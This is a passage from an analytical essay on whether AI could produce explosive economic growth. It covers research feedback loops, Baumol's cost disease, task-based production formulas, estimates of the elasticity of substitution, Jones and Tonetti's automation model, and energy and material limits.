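So far, AI has raised GDP very little compared with how much its test scores have risen. Better AI can raise output, and higher output can provide more compute for training better AI. For this loop to sustain itself on its own, each point on the Epoch index would have to raise output by about 15 percent. At that rate, the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 would have multiplied world output almost twelvefold, but the world economy has grown by only a few percent a year. The loop that does operate is financial and runs inside AI companies, whose revenue has roughly tripled each year and whose investors pay for most of the new chips.

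AI might also improve without becoming broadly useful. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise output elsewhere. The feedback loop needs only narrow abilities. An AI that excelled at programming, mathematics and other work that can be checked quickly and clearly could keep improving its own algorithms while remaining mediocre at running a building site or calming an angry customer. Its progress could extend to other kinds of work, for example if it found algorithms that learn new jobs from very little data, but nothing in the model guarantees that.

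Surveys suggest the gap is still wide. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8 percent over the next three. Workers displaced by AI also need time to find jobs in other occupations. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) includes this delay in the model behind Anthropic's three scenarios.

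Progress on a few tasks could spread to the rest of the economy through data. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) model an economy in which doing a task produces data that helps AI do it better. That data can also help with similar tasks, so automation can spread from one to the next. If these spillovers are weak, a core of data-rich industries automates quickly and keeps improving, while people still do most of the work elsewhere.

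In this model, growth eventually becomes explosive if the economy keeps accumulating capital, even when tasks are strong complements. With a fixed capital stock, the share of tasks that people do shrinks more and more slowly. Machines could do the remaining tasks, but firms keep hiring people because machines are still too inefficient at them to be worth the cost. Farboodi and colleagues find that explosive growth could take a long time to arrive if little useful data reaches the industries outside the core.

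## How tasks that AI cannot do hold back the whole economy

Industries that improve slowly can hold back the whole economy, however fast other industries improve. Economists explained why in the 1960s. To apply the argument to AI, they now divide all work into tasks and consider what happens when machines can do most of them but not all. The result depends mainly on the share of tasks left to people and on the elasticity of substitution (σ) between tasks.

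### Baumol's cost disease

Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, contrasted manufacturing with live music. Air conditioner buyers don't know or care how much labor went into the product, so manufacturers can use less every year. At a concert, the labor is the product. A half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half person-hours to perform, and audiences would object to any attempt to use less. Baumol put teaching in the same group, because people judge its quality partly by class size.

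Musicians' pay rises even when their productivity doesn't, because workers can move between industries and orchestras have to compete with factories for them. In Baumol's example, productivity and wages in manufacturing both rise 2 percent a year, so the labor cost of an air conditioner stays the same. Performing a quintet takes as much labor as ever, so it costs 2 percent more every year and twice as much after 35 years. Economists call this rise in cost, caused by productivity growth in other industries, Baumol's cost disease.

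Buyers may respond by giving up the expensive service, as wealthy families gave up large staffed houses. Such services shrink to a small luxury trade and barely affect overall growth. But if people keep buying concerts, schooling and health care in the same proportion to manufactured goods, workers have to move out of factories and into services. In Baumol's model, output then grows at

productivity growth in factories × share of workers still in factories

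and that share keeps falling. If half the workers start in factories and productivity there grows 3 percent a year, total growth starts at 1.5 percent and falls to about 0.5 percent after 50 years. Raising productivity growth in factories to 30 percent a year gives total growth of 15 percent at first, but only 1.4 percent ten years later. In both cases, output can never more than double, because half the work was in services to begin with.

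Baumol accepted that the line between the two groups was a matter of degree. Recordings and broadcasts had already become close substitutes for live performance, with far higher productivity. He thought there was no substitute for a physician's personal attention, a claim that people who expect rapid growth from AI now dispute.

### Why fast-improving industries shrink

An industry's share of GDP can shrink as the industry becomes more productive, as happened with farming. Benjamin Jones, an economist who reviewed Davidson's report on explosive growth, notes that in 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single combine harvester. Farming once made up about half of GDP and now makes up a couple of percent, because food became cheap. GDP growth weights each good by its share of spending, so even a spectacular improvement in harvesting would now add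 very little to growth.

The amount of calculation a dollar buys has grown by more than 30 percent a year, yet computing remains a small part of the economy. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, puts its share of US output at under 5 percent since the mid-1980s. People have 100 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s but are nowhere near that much more productive. Jones explains that a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which one.

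### The formula for output made from many tasks

Economists usually capture this with a formula in which every task is necessary:

Y = A × [average of X^(−(1−σ)/σ)]^(−σ/(1−σ))

X is the amount of each task that people or machines do, and σ is below 1. When σ is 0.5, both exponents equal −1, and the formula becomes the harmonic mean. In an economy with two tasks and A equal to 1, doing one unit of each gives an output of 1. If the second task stays at one unit, raising the first to ten units increases output only to about 1.8, and an unlimited amount of the first would increase it only to 2.

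Now let AI make some tasks free. Firms that minimize their costs spend on each task in proportion to its part of the sum inside the brackets. Let x be the share of spending that went to the newly free tasks. As the amount of those tasks becomes unlimited, their part of the sum falls to zero, leaving 1 − x of the old total. Output therefore rises by a factor of

(1 − x)^(−σ/(1−σ))

Charles Jones applies this to software, which makes up 2 percent of US GDP. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, free and unlimited software would multiply output by 1/0.98, an increase of about 2 percent.

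This calculation leaves every worker in place. If people whose tasks AI has taken over move into the remaining ones, output rises further. Let f be the fraction of tasks that stay human, with all tasks equally important at the start. Each remaining task then gets 1/f times as many workers, so the total gain is

f^(−σ/(1−σ)) × 1/f = f^(−1/(1−σ))

Erdil and Besiroglu use this version. If only humans can do a tenth of tasks and σ is 0.5, free machines raise output tenfold, and moving workers into those tasks raises it tenfold again. The first section gave growth rates for this hundredfold increase over transitions of different lengths.

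| Tasks that stay human (f) | σ close to 0 | σ = 1/3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 1.02 times | 1.03 times | 1.04 times | 1.06 times |
| 70% | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 50% | 2 | 2.8 | 4 | 8 |
| 25% | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 |
| 10% | 10 | 32 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

Skeptics and optimists can both use this formula because they put different numbers into it. Charles Jones considers an industry with 2 percent of GDP, while Erdil and Besiroglu consider AI that does 90 percent of all tasks. Whether workers move to the tasks AI cannot do makes little difference in Jones's example, where it raises the gain from 2 to 4 percent, but a very large difference in the other. The 70 percent row roughly matches the estimate that people could do about 30 percent of US work remotely. AI that did all of that work for free, but nothing physical, would about double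 output at σ = 0.5. Spread over ten years, that would add about 7 percentage points to annual growth.

Similar choices explain a disagreement between Benjamin Jones and Davidson. Jones calculated that making half of all tasks infinitely productive would raise income by only 50 percent, while Davidson replied that output would quadruple. If workers stay in their original tasks, the formula gives Jones's figure when σ is about 0.37 and Davidson's when σ is 2/3. If the displaced workers moved into the other half of tasks, output would be twice as high in each case, reaching three times its original level with Jones's σ and eight times with Davidson's.

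Charles Jones also says that making 17 of 20 links in a chain infinitely strong may have modest effects. That holds if workers can't move between links and σ, the elasticity of substitution between them, is very low. If σ is 0.2, spending on each link is equal and workers don't move, output rises by 60 percent. But if all the workers move to the last three links, output rises to at least 6.7 times its original level, even when σ is close to 0.

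The table assumes that machines do their tasks for free, which exaggerates the largest gains. If machines did their tasks at a hundredth of the human cost, automating 90 percent of tasks with σ at 0.5 would raise output 28-fold instead of 100-fold. Erdil and Besiroglu similarly argue that if AI workers only ever supplied nine times as much labor as people do, output could rise at most tenfold, even with full automation.

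### Steady growth while automation advances

All the gains in the table are level effects. If AI took over 90 percent of tasks and then stopped, growth would eventually fall back to the rate at which people improved at the remaining 10 percent. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, 2017) studies what happens if automation continues.

In Aghion and colleagues' main example, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, so the economy approaches full automation without reaching it. If the share of tasks left to people (f) falls by 1 percent a year and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, the formula gives growth of 2 percent a year. Growth stays steady because workers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. In the paper's simulation, machines' share of tasks approaches 100 percent, but their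 share of income levels off at about a third because they do their tasks so cheaply. People continue to earn the other two-thirds. This could explain how automation has continued since the Industrial Revolution without making growth speed up.

Growing 30 percent a year in the same way would require machines to take over about 12 percent of the remaining tasks every year. Capital would also have to grow fast enough to equip those tasks. Aghion and colleagues note that if automation outpaces investment by too much, machines' share of income can approach 100 percent. Growth then depends on how fast capital can accumulate, as in a fully automated economy.

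Steady growth is also a special case, because it requires automation to be the only source of technical progress. The three economists call this too extreme, since machines also get better at tasks they already do. When the economists add such improvements to the model, either growth or machines' share of income generally rises over time. They get closer to the US record by alternating 30-year periods of automation with 30-year pauses, but they chose that pattern to fit the data, so it is weak evidence of what AI will do.

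Tasks that AI cannot do can also slow research. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, an essay by the journalist Arjun Ramani and the Google DeepMind engineer Zhengdong Wang, gives the example of a researcher who must summarize papers and then pipette fluids into test tubes. If AI does only the summaries, the researcher's pace still depends on the pipetting. In Aghion and colleagues' model, automating some research tasks once raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate, as long as new ideas keep getting harder to find. Automating a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks every year does raise the growth rate. If σ is 0.5 and the fraction is 1 percent, effective research effort grows an extra 2 percent a year. With r at 0.32, that adds about 0.6 percentage points to TFP growth.

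The exception is complete automation, where no scarce human task holds back output and growth can rise without limit, as in the fully automated economies of the previous section. Over a few decades, though, the difference between nearly complete and complete automation matters less. With σ at 0.5, automating 99 percent of tasks could raise output up to 10,000-fold, enough for 35 years of growth at 30 percent a year.

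### Why the gains come late

If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, they automate fewer tasks every year. If they instead take over the same number each year, each newly automated task removes a larger part of the remaining bottleneck. Going from 100 to 99 human tasks gives each remaining task about 1 percent more workers, while going from 10 to 9 gives each about 11 percent more.

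The next table assumes that automation takes 40 years at an even pace, that σ is 0.5, and that machines do each task at a hundredth of the human cost.

| Years since the start | Tasks still done by people | Output | Average growth over the previous ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75% | 1.7 times the start | 5% |
| 20 | 50% | 3.3 times | 7% |
| 30 | 25% | 9.5 times | 11% |
| 40 | 0% | 100 times | 27% |

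Automating the first half of the tasks triples output, and automating the second half multiplies it by 30. Growth passes 30 percent only in the last three years, when it reaches 50 percent. Halfway through, people might reasonably conclude that AI had raised growth to 7 percent and would raise it no further.

Erdil and Besiroglu use this pattern to answer the objection that slow automation would spread the gains over too many years. They accept that a 10,000-fold increase in output, spread evenly over 80 years, would mean growth of only about 12 percent a year. But they argue that the gains would be uneven, because the last tasks automated are worth the most. They also think automation would take 30 to 40 years at the slowest. By their largest plausible estimate, full automation would need about ten billion times as much computation as training AI with a noticeable effect on the economy.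 They expect better chips, better software and more spending to close that gap fairly quickly.

The pattern supports them less if automation is even slower. Under the table's assumptions, automation at a steady pace over a century would give peak growth of 19 percent. If σ were 1/3, the peak would be 32 percent, because stronger bottlenecks delay more of the gains until the end.

Automation may also not proceed at an even pace. If the last tasks are the hardest, it could slow down, moving the economy back toward the steady growth that Aghion and colleagues describe. But the last tasks could be automated quickly if AI speeds up its own development. Much of the disagreement about bottlenecks is therefore over whether progress slows or accelerates as fewer tasks remain.

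### The dispute over the last tasks

Benjamin Jones thinks growth of 30 percent is very unlikely. In his view, "it's actually the things we want but are bad at that matter," such as repairing a broken window, treating a broken limb and traveling across town. He also doubts that automating a task would be enough. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but more cars wouldn't get anyone across town faster and could make traffic worse. To make travel many times more productive, someone would have to invent a much faster vehicle. This objection is stronger than the standard one because it could hold even if machines did everything people do now.

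Davidson answered that output could grow very quickly before bottlenecks took hold. AI could also give people expert help with the tasks that remain, for example by guiding a plumber or factory worker in real time. In the formula, doubling what people accomplish in every remaining task doubles output. He also expected AI to control robots in construction or to provide new things that people would value highly, such as much longer lives.

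Jones replied that he saw no reason for a delay, since the price of a service falls as soon as it becomes plentiful. Prices do fall this way, but the formula already accounts for it. Output can still multiply several times if AI takes over enough tasks. Jones found a limited period of 30 percent growth, such as a decade, more plausible. Ten years at that rate would raise output about 14-fold. According to the first table, this is possible at σ = 0.5 if AI takes over roughly three-quarters of all tasks.

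Ramani and Wang focus on which tasks AI would still be unable to do. They point out that progress in robotics has lagged far behind progress in language, and that housing, health care, manufacturing and transport all involve physical work. Much knowledge is also tacit, meaning that experts can't or don't write it down, so AI can't learn it from text. As evidence that people underestimate how hard the last tasks are to automate, they cite a review of 31 industry predictions about self-driving cars, in which all 27 predictions whose dates had passed were wrong.

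They doubted in their essay that companies would pay the hundreds of billions of dollars needed to train much larger models, but companies have since spent that much on AI hardware. Their argument about hard final tasks has held up better. Charles Jones pointed out in 2026 that radiologists were more numerous and better paid than in 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them. Radiologists do more than read scans, so automating one part of the job made the rest more valuable. But Jones also counts self-driving cars as a weak link that engineers eventually overcame, more than 20 years after the American government's 2005 contest for driverless vehicles. These examples are better evidence that hard tasks cause long delays than that they set permanent limits.

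Erdil and Besiroglu complain that many bottleneck arguments lack numbers. The criticism applies to Ramani and Wang, who say that making writing a hundred times faster might only double the economy but don't estimate how much work AI will be unable to do. Their doubling matches the formula if writing starts with half of all spending, σ is 0.5 and workers don't change jobs. If writers could become builders, output would more than triple.

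Optimists also expect firms to work hardest on whatever is holding them back. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) criticizes the model in Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), partly because new ideas in it raise productivity across all tasks instead of targeting bottlenecks. Coey suggests adding digital workers, and tasks that people and AI do together. These changes would probably speed up growth in the model. But firms and governments already had strong reasons to make health care and education cheaper, and those services still became more expensive relative to goods, so AI would have to succeed where earlier technologies did not.

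How soon AI could automate tasks affects growth forecasts as much as the structure of the economic model does. In Charles Jones's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 percent in 2040. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts at least 30 percent by then, because its author expects automation sooner.

### People who check AI's work

People may keep doing some tasks because AI is too unreliable to work alone. Erdil and Besiroglu give the example of language models that cite papers that don't exist. If developers can't fix such errors, a person will have to check the output wherever accuracy matters. People may also give AI systems less independence because they don't trust the systems' goals, which would leave human managers making the key decisions. Unreliability and distrust would both raise f, and consumers' tastes and the law could too.

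Oversight limits growth even if it takes little time. Suppose a lawyer needs ten hours to draft a contract but one hour to check an AI's draft. The lawyer can then handle at most ten times as many contracts, however fast or cheap the AI becomes. Further gains require AI reliable enough that the lawyer can check less of its work, or a second system that people trust to do the checking.

AI could also create more work for the people who have to respond to its output. Ramani and Wang quote a journalist's example in which a resident uses GPT-4 to write a 1,000-page objection to a building project in five minutes, and an official then has to answer it. Unless the official can use AI too, the permit takes longer.

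Erdil and Besiroglu accept that oversight could block explosive growth if humans still had to do a quarter of tasks and σ were about 1/3. Output would then rise eightfold, which would mean 30 percent annual growth only if the rise took no more than about eight years. They consider both assumptions pessimistic and call it unlikely that oversight would block explosive growth, which on their scale means a 10 to 33 percent chance.

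They also warn against treating the objections that some tasks will remain human as independent, because they all depend on σ. If σ is 2/3, output could rise 64-fold even with a quarter of tasks left to people, so unreliable AI, legal limits and a preference for human service would all be weaker obstacles. If σ is close to 0, the gain is only fourfold, and any one of these obstacles could prevent explosive growth.

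## What past automation says about the strength of bottlenecks

Most arguments about scarce tasks depend on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily other tasks can make up for the scarce ones. Economists can't derive σ from theory, so they look at past automation, which suggests σ is well below 1. Past automation is a much weaker guide to how fast AI will take over the remaining work, which matters just as much.

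### A century and a half of steady growth

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870. Apart from the Depression and the Second World War, that trend barely changed as Americans adopted electric motors, cars, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post by the economist Timothy Taylor, quotes Charles Jones's observation that many of these inventions also automated parts of research. A feedback loop between automated research and faster growth has therefore had several chances to start.

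Bottlenecks are one explanation for the steady trend in growth. Each invention made some tasks much cheaper, and growth then depended on the tasks it hadn't improved. Jones offers another in slides for a February 2026 talk. Ideas get harder to find, so growth might have slowed without these inventions, each of which arrived in time to keep it near 2 percent. AI could then be the latest such invention. He calls this view pessimistic but possible. Both explanations fit the trend, so we can't infer σ from it alone.

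The trend also comes from narrower machines. Electric motors replaced muscle power and computers replaced clerks' arithmetic, but no earlier machine could learn most of the work that people do.

### Cheap chips and the income they earn

Computing is a more direct test, because its price has fallen so much. Jones and Tonetti find that computers' share of private-sector income was about 3.7 percent before the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and 4.3 percent at its height, and has since dropped to 3.0 percent. They take this as a sign that σ is below 1, since the share would otherwise have grown.

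The size of the drop can also be used to estimate σ. In a simple model where the uses of goods don't change, a good's share of spending varies with its price raised to the power 1 − σ. If a dollar had bought 30 percent more computing each year for the 24 years after 2000, it would have bought about 540 times as much by the end. With σ at 0.3, computing's share would then have fallen about eightyfold, to roughly 0.05 percent. The actual fall, from 4.3 to 3.0 percent, corresponds to a σ of about 0.94. Some equipment in the statistics became cheaper more slowly than chips did, but even if prices fell by only 10 percent a year, σ would still be about 0.86.

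Either bottlenecks around computing were weak, or they were strong and computing's share of income held up because firms kept finding new tasks for computers. Jones and Tonetti believe the second explanation. The share alone can't show which is right, because it reflects only the net effect of cheaper computing and wider use.

*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (William Nordhaus, 2021) presents a model in which growth accelerates without limit if information technology can substitute well enough for other inputs. Nordhaus looked for signs of this acceleration, including a rising share of spending on information goods, faster productivity growth and a rising share of income going to capital. Most of the tests were negative, with capital's share of income among the few exceptions, and he concluded that the acceleration was not near.

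In the figures Jones and Tonetti use, capital's share of private-sector income rose from 33 percent in 2000 to 42 percent in 2023. Higher profit margins can also raise capital's share, so the increase doesn't show that machines have become good substitutes for workers.

### Substitution between machines and workers

Economists have often estimated the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, which measures how far firms replace workers with equipment when wages rise. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a review in which Knoblach and colleagues (2020) put it between 0.45 and 0.87 for the US. Jones and Tonetti cite another review, in which Gechert and colleagues (2022) argue for a mean of 0.3, along with estimates of 0.5 to 0.7 by Oberfield and Raval (2021) and 0.4 to 0.5 by Alwyn Young (2025).

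None of these is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If wages rise and a warehouse replaces porters with forklifts, it has substituted machines for workers within one task. But more forklifts can't replace the person who keeps the warehouse's accounts.

Jones and Tonetti argue that the measured elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is an upper limit on σ, the elasticity between tasks. The two would be equal if machines and people each kept to a fixed set of tasks. In practice, firms also respond to higher wages by giving more tasks to machines, which raises the measured elasticity above σ. Jones and Tonetti therefore set σ at 0.3.

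The argument is sound within its model, but it applies only when the estimates of σ and the tasks cover the same period. Many studies measure how firms adjust over a few years. Over several decades, σ could be higher because people can redesign products and whole industries to need less of a scarce task.

The next table applies the previous section's formula to these values, which assumes that machines do their tasks for free and that displaced workers move to the remaining tasks.

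| σ | Source of the value | Output if machines do half of all tasks | Output if machines do nine-tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Gechert and colleagues; Jones and Tonetti's choice | 2.7 times the start | 27 times |
| 0.45 | Middle of Young's range; low end for Knoblach and colleagues | 3.5 times | 66 times |
| 0.7 | High end for Oberfield and Raval | 10 times | about 2,200 times |
| 0.87 | High end for Knoblach and colleagues | about 200 times | about 49 million times |

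The bottom rows are absurd as forecasts because machines are never free, but they show how weak the bottleneck becomes as σ approaches 1. Even the 27-fold increase in the top row leaves room for explosive growth. It is enough for 12 years of growth at 30 percent a year, provided that machines take over nine-tenths of tasks in that time.

Young also found that when productivity growth is divided between capital and labor, the productivity of capital appears to have fallen, which supports the idea that tasks are complements. Jones and Tonetti confirm this, with a decline of 1 percent a year in the US private sector since 1950, even though machines have improved. They attribute the decline to automation, which spreads the available machines over more tasks, so each task gets less equipment. When tasks are complements (σ below 1), this lowers the measured productivity of capital even if every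 machine is better than the one it replaced.

### Separating better machines from better people

Jones and Tonetti use this model to ask how much of past growth came from automation. A firm gives a task to a machine when the machine becomes cheaper than a worker. The two cost the same at that point, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine improves faster than the worker would have. If a harvester improves by 4 percent a year, harvesting a field costs less than half as much after 20 years, while a person with a scythe would hardly have improved.

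They express this as

TFP growth = P + s × (M − L)

Here L is how much people improve at their tasks each year, M is how much machines improve at theirs, and s is capital's share of income. P is L plus any productivity growth from other sources, such as better-quality products.

National accounts report TFP growth and capital's share, but not P or M − L. To find P, Jones and Tonetti start from a measure of how productive labor has become, which grew by 2.3 percent a year in the private sector from 1950 to 2023. Part of that growth came from concentrating the same workers on fewer tasks. If the share of tasks left to people shrinks by x percent a year, this adds x/(1 − σ) percentage points to annual growth in the measure. They estimate x at 1.7, which with σ at 0.3 gives 2.4 points and leaves about −0.1 percent a year for P.

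Nearly all of the 1.2 percent TFP growth must then have come from machines. Capital earned 35 percent of income on average, so machines must have improved about 3.6 points a year faster than people. In the five industries Jones and Tonetti studied separately, the gap ranged from 3.2 points in agriculture to 9.5 in computers.

The finding that people barely improved in 73 years excludes the effect of longer schooling, which the official statistics have already taken out. Jones and Tonetti also think today's graduates would probably not be much better than those of 1950 at inverting a matrix or writing an essay without a computer.

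The calculation assumes that the tasks firms automate next require at least as much labor as the average remaining task. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that work people find hard, such as chess, is often easy for machines, while things people find easy, such as walking and seeing, are often hard for them.

### Dating automation with an AI research tool

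The 1.7 percent a year is based on answers from ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports. Jones and Tonetti used it because no statistical agency records which tasks machines do. They had also considered hiring research assistants to search the literature on each industry. They first asked Deep Research for 100 to 150 essential tasks in an industry that people could in principle do and that firms already needed decades ago, such as engine assembly and windshield installation in car manufacturing. They then asked what percentage of each task machines did at ten-year intervals, and averaged the answers.

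By this measure, machines did 33 percent of private-sector tasks in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. The share is about half in retail and above 85 percent in computer manufacturing. The pace of automation across the private sector has been fairly stable, slowing slightly since 2000. In Aghion and colleagues' model, growth stays steady only if that pace is stable.

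Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic," and the result depends heavily on it. When they halve the automation rate, the gap between machines and people in the private sector shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Improvement in people and other sources then accounts for 1.1 of the 1.2 points of TFP growth, and automation for almost none.

The rate may be too high, because every task on the lists has to be one that people already did decades ago, which leaves out newer work such as repairing computers. If new jobs for people keep appearing, the share of work left to people shrinks more slowly than the lists suggest. Jones and Tonetti deal with this by treating new methods as better ways of doing old tasks, so that a hoe, an ox-drawn plow and a satellite-guided tractor are three ways to till the soil. This works well for farming, but it's less clear which task from 1950 corresponds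 to designing a website.

### What if automation had stopped in 1950?

Jones and Tonetti estimate how much growth the country would have lost if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. Those tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen to practically zero by 2023, instead of 42 percent, and further improvements in machines would have added almost nothing to growth. TFP would have grown by about 0.2 percent a year instead of 1.2, a loss of 87 percent.

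In the estimates for individual industries, automation stops in 1987, which leaves less time for losses to build up. The loss is 20 percent of TFP growth in computers, about half in retail and software, and 57 percent in motor vehicles. In agriculture, where automation stops in 1950, the loss is 28 percent.

The 87 percent figure shows why automation had to keep spreading if tasks are complements, but it doesn't test whether they are, because the calculation assumes a value for σ. At σ = 0.1 the loss is 57 percent, and at 0.5 it is 134 percent, so TFP would have fallen. Jones and Tonetti also assume that machines would have kept improving at their historical pace, although inventors who couldn't apply machines to new tasks would presumably have worked on other things.

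### Two simulated futures

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. A fixed share of output funds it, and new ideas make machines better and people slightly better. As machines improve, firms give them more tasks, which raises output and so funds more research. The returns to research (r) in the model are one-third, close to Erdil and Besiroglu's 0.32.

In the first simulation, AI continues the pattern of the whole private sector since 1950. Growth in income per person rises only from 2 percent a year to 2.5 percent by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be with constant growth. In the second, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. This simulation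 starts with growth of 4.2 percent in 2020, about twice the actual rate, so its dates are best read as years since a jump in growth that has not yet shown up in GDP.

Each simulation has three versions: machines eventually do every task, people always keep 3 percent of tasks, or people's share shrinks toward zero without reaching it. Their long-run outcomes are completely different. Growth explodes in the first and falls to 0.5 percent, the rate at which people improve, in the second. But in the slow simulation, the three paths look the same for the next 75 years. For forecasts of this century, the pace of automation therefore matters more than whether some tasks will stay human forever.

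Whether growth explodes when people's share shrinks toward zero depends on Φ, the strength of the loop from ideas to output and back to ideas. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. Jones and Tonetti give an approximation based on measurable quantities:

Φ ≈ (L + x/(1 − σ)) / growth rate of total output

Φ is almost exactly 1 when L is 0.5 percent, x is 1.7 percent, σ is 0.3 and total output grows by 3 percent. The fuller calculation gives 0.95. For the computer industry, Φ is about 2.

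On the historical evidence, the economy is therefore close to the threshold. By the approximation, automating 1.75 percent of the remaining tasks a year instead of 1.7 would be enough to reach it, and raising σ to 0.5 would push Φ to 1.3. Below the threshold, growth per person eventually settles at Φ/(1 − Φ) times the growth rate of population. If population grows by 1 percent a year, that is 19 percent a year with Φ at 0.95 and 9 percent with Φ at 0.9, though at 0.95 the economy would take a very long time to get there. These long-run forecasts are too sensitive to Φ to be worth much. The slow start is a more robust result, because growth would also accelerate over many decades if Φ were slightly above 1.

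### How the results have changed

Jones and Tonetti label the paper preliminary, and its numbers have changed. The table compares their January 2026 draft, their March draft and slides that Jones showed in May.

| | January | March | May |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people, per year | at least 5 points | at least 3 points | |
| TFP growth lost if automation had stopped in 1950 | essentially all | 87% | |
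| Extra income by 2040 in the slow simulation | 4% | 3% | 4% |
| Extra income by 2060 in the slow simulation | 19% | 13% | 15% |
| Growth in 2040 in the fast simulation | | about 10% | 13% |

Balsinde's *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a seminar the two economists gave in February, puts automation's contribution at around half of past growth. That may be the same finding measured against a different base, since TFP growth is only about half of labor productivity growth.

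The value of σ has changed most. *The Slow Singularity*, from the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives, quotes an early draft with a σ of 0.5. In that draft, output would rise by 50 percent if AI did all cognitive work, worth a third of GDP, for free and without limit. At the March draft's σ of 0.3, output would rise by a little under 20 percent. Taylor's summary on Conversable Economist of Jones's published essay gives a 19 percent rise if AI replaces half of the economy's inputs, which implies a σ of 0.2. At that value, free and unlimited cognitive work worth a third of GDP would raise output by only 11 percent.

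If the displaced workers moved into the remaining jobs, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be nearly 50 percent instead of 20 percent, even with no extra equipment. The slow simulation changed much less between versions because Jones and Tonetti fit it to the same historical growth each time.

### Why critics expect faster automation

Coey accepts the paper as an account of the past but doubts that its parameters will hold in the future, because the data cover the decades before recent AI and AI may change the numbers that Jones and Tonetti hold fixed. AI could help scientists find and combine earlier work, which would slow the rate at which progress gets harder, and help them choose better experiments. The model also has a single stock of ideas, so it can't represent AI that improves AI faster than it improves everything else. Coey admits that suggesting such extensions to the model is far easier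 than building them.

The Bayesian Investor blog makes a narrower objection to the timetable. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people will probably do for at least several decades, including helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. The blog predicts that general-purpose robots will arrive by about 2030, allowing AI to outperform people at whichever of these tasks growth requires. It also notes that the paper's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI that can learn many kinds of work.

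With σ at 0.3, growth of 30 percent a year from automation alone requires automating about 17 percent of the remaining tasks every year, which is ten times the historical rate and four times the rate in the computer industry. People still did 19 percent of tasks in 2023. If the economy automated at this pace from 2026, they would do only about 1.5 percent by 2040.

The blog's main evidence for such a large speedup in automation is that AI can complete increasingly long software tasks in tests by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models. The author claims that this trend will extend to physical work, which the tests don't measure. He is only partly right that σ stops mattering once people are no longer the bottleneck, because σ would still determine how much a shortage of anything else holds back output, and he expects energy to be one such limit.

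Still, Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation shouldn't count as independent evidence that AI will be slow, because it assumes that machines will keep improving at their historical rate. Their fast simulation shows that, even with σ at 0.3, growth could reach 10 percent within two decades if automation sped up to the computer industry's pace.

### More code but few extra programs

AI has advanced furthest in software, so bottlenecks should be visible there first. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match (summarized by MIT Sloan in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*).

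One would expect this if designing, testing and reviewing a program still took people's time. But the gap is consistent with quite different values of σ. With a typical increase of 180 percent, it fits a σ of 0.3 if coding makes up about half the cost of a release, and a σ of 1, which means no bottleneck in the strict sense, if coding makes up a quarter. To estimate σ from these figures, researchers would need to know coding's share of the cost. Some of the extra code may also have little value, in which case useful coding increased by less and the bottleneck is weaker than it looks.

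## Energy, materials, land and construction

Writing software takes little besides computers and people's time. Most other output also needs energy, metal, land and buildings, and an economy full of machines would need far more of all four. The Earth has enough sunlight and ore for an economy many times larger than today's. The speed at which people or robots could dig, smelt and build is a more serious limit, especially in the early years.

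### Sunlight, land and metal

Erdil and Besiroglu give inconsistent figures for how far energy use could grow. They put it at about a thousandfold, but they also say that people use around 0.01 percent of the energy reaching the Earth, which would leave room for a ten-thousandfold increase.

Current data support the higher figure, with sunlight at about 9,000 times current energy use. NASA Earth Observatory's *Earth's Energy Budget* puts incoming sunlight at 340 watts per square meter, averaged over the whole globe, or 1.7 × 10^17 watts over the Earth's 510 million square kilometers. World energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026*, which is an average of 1.9 × 10^13 watts. The lower figure seems to come from multiplying the 340 watts by the area of the Earth's disc, which is only a quarter of its surface. Erdil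 and Besiroglu also put energy use at about twice its actual level.

Only 48 percent of this sunlight, or about 163 watts per square meter, warms the surface. A panel that converts a fifth of that yields 33 watts per square meter. Panels covering 1 percent of the world's habitable land would generate 1.7 times as much energy as people now get from all sources. About two-thirds of today's energy supply escapes as waste heat, so the same panels could do about five times the useful work of the current energy system.

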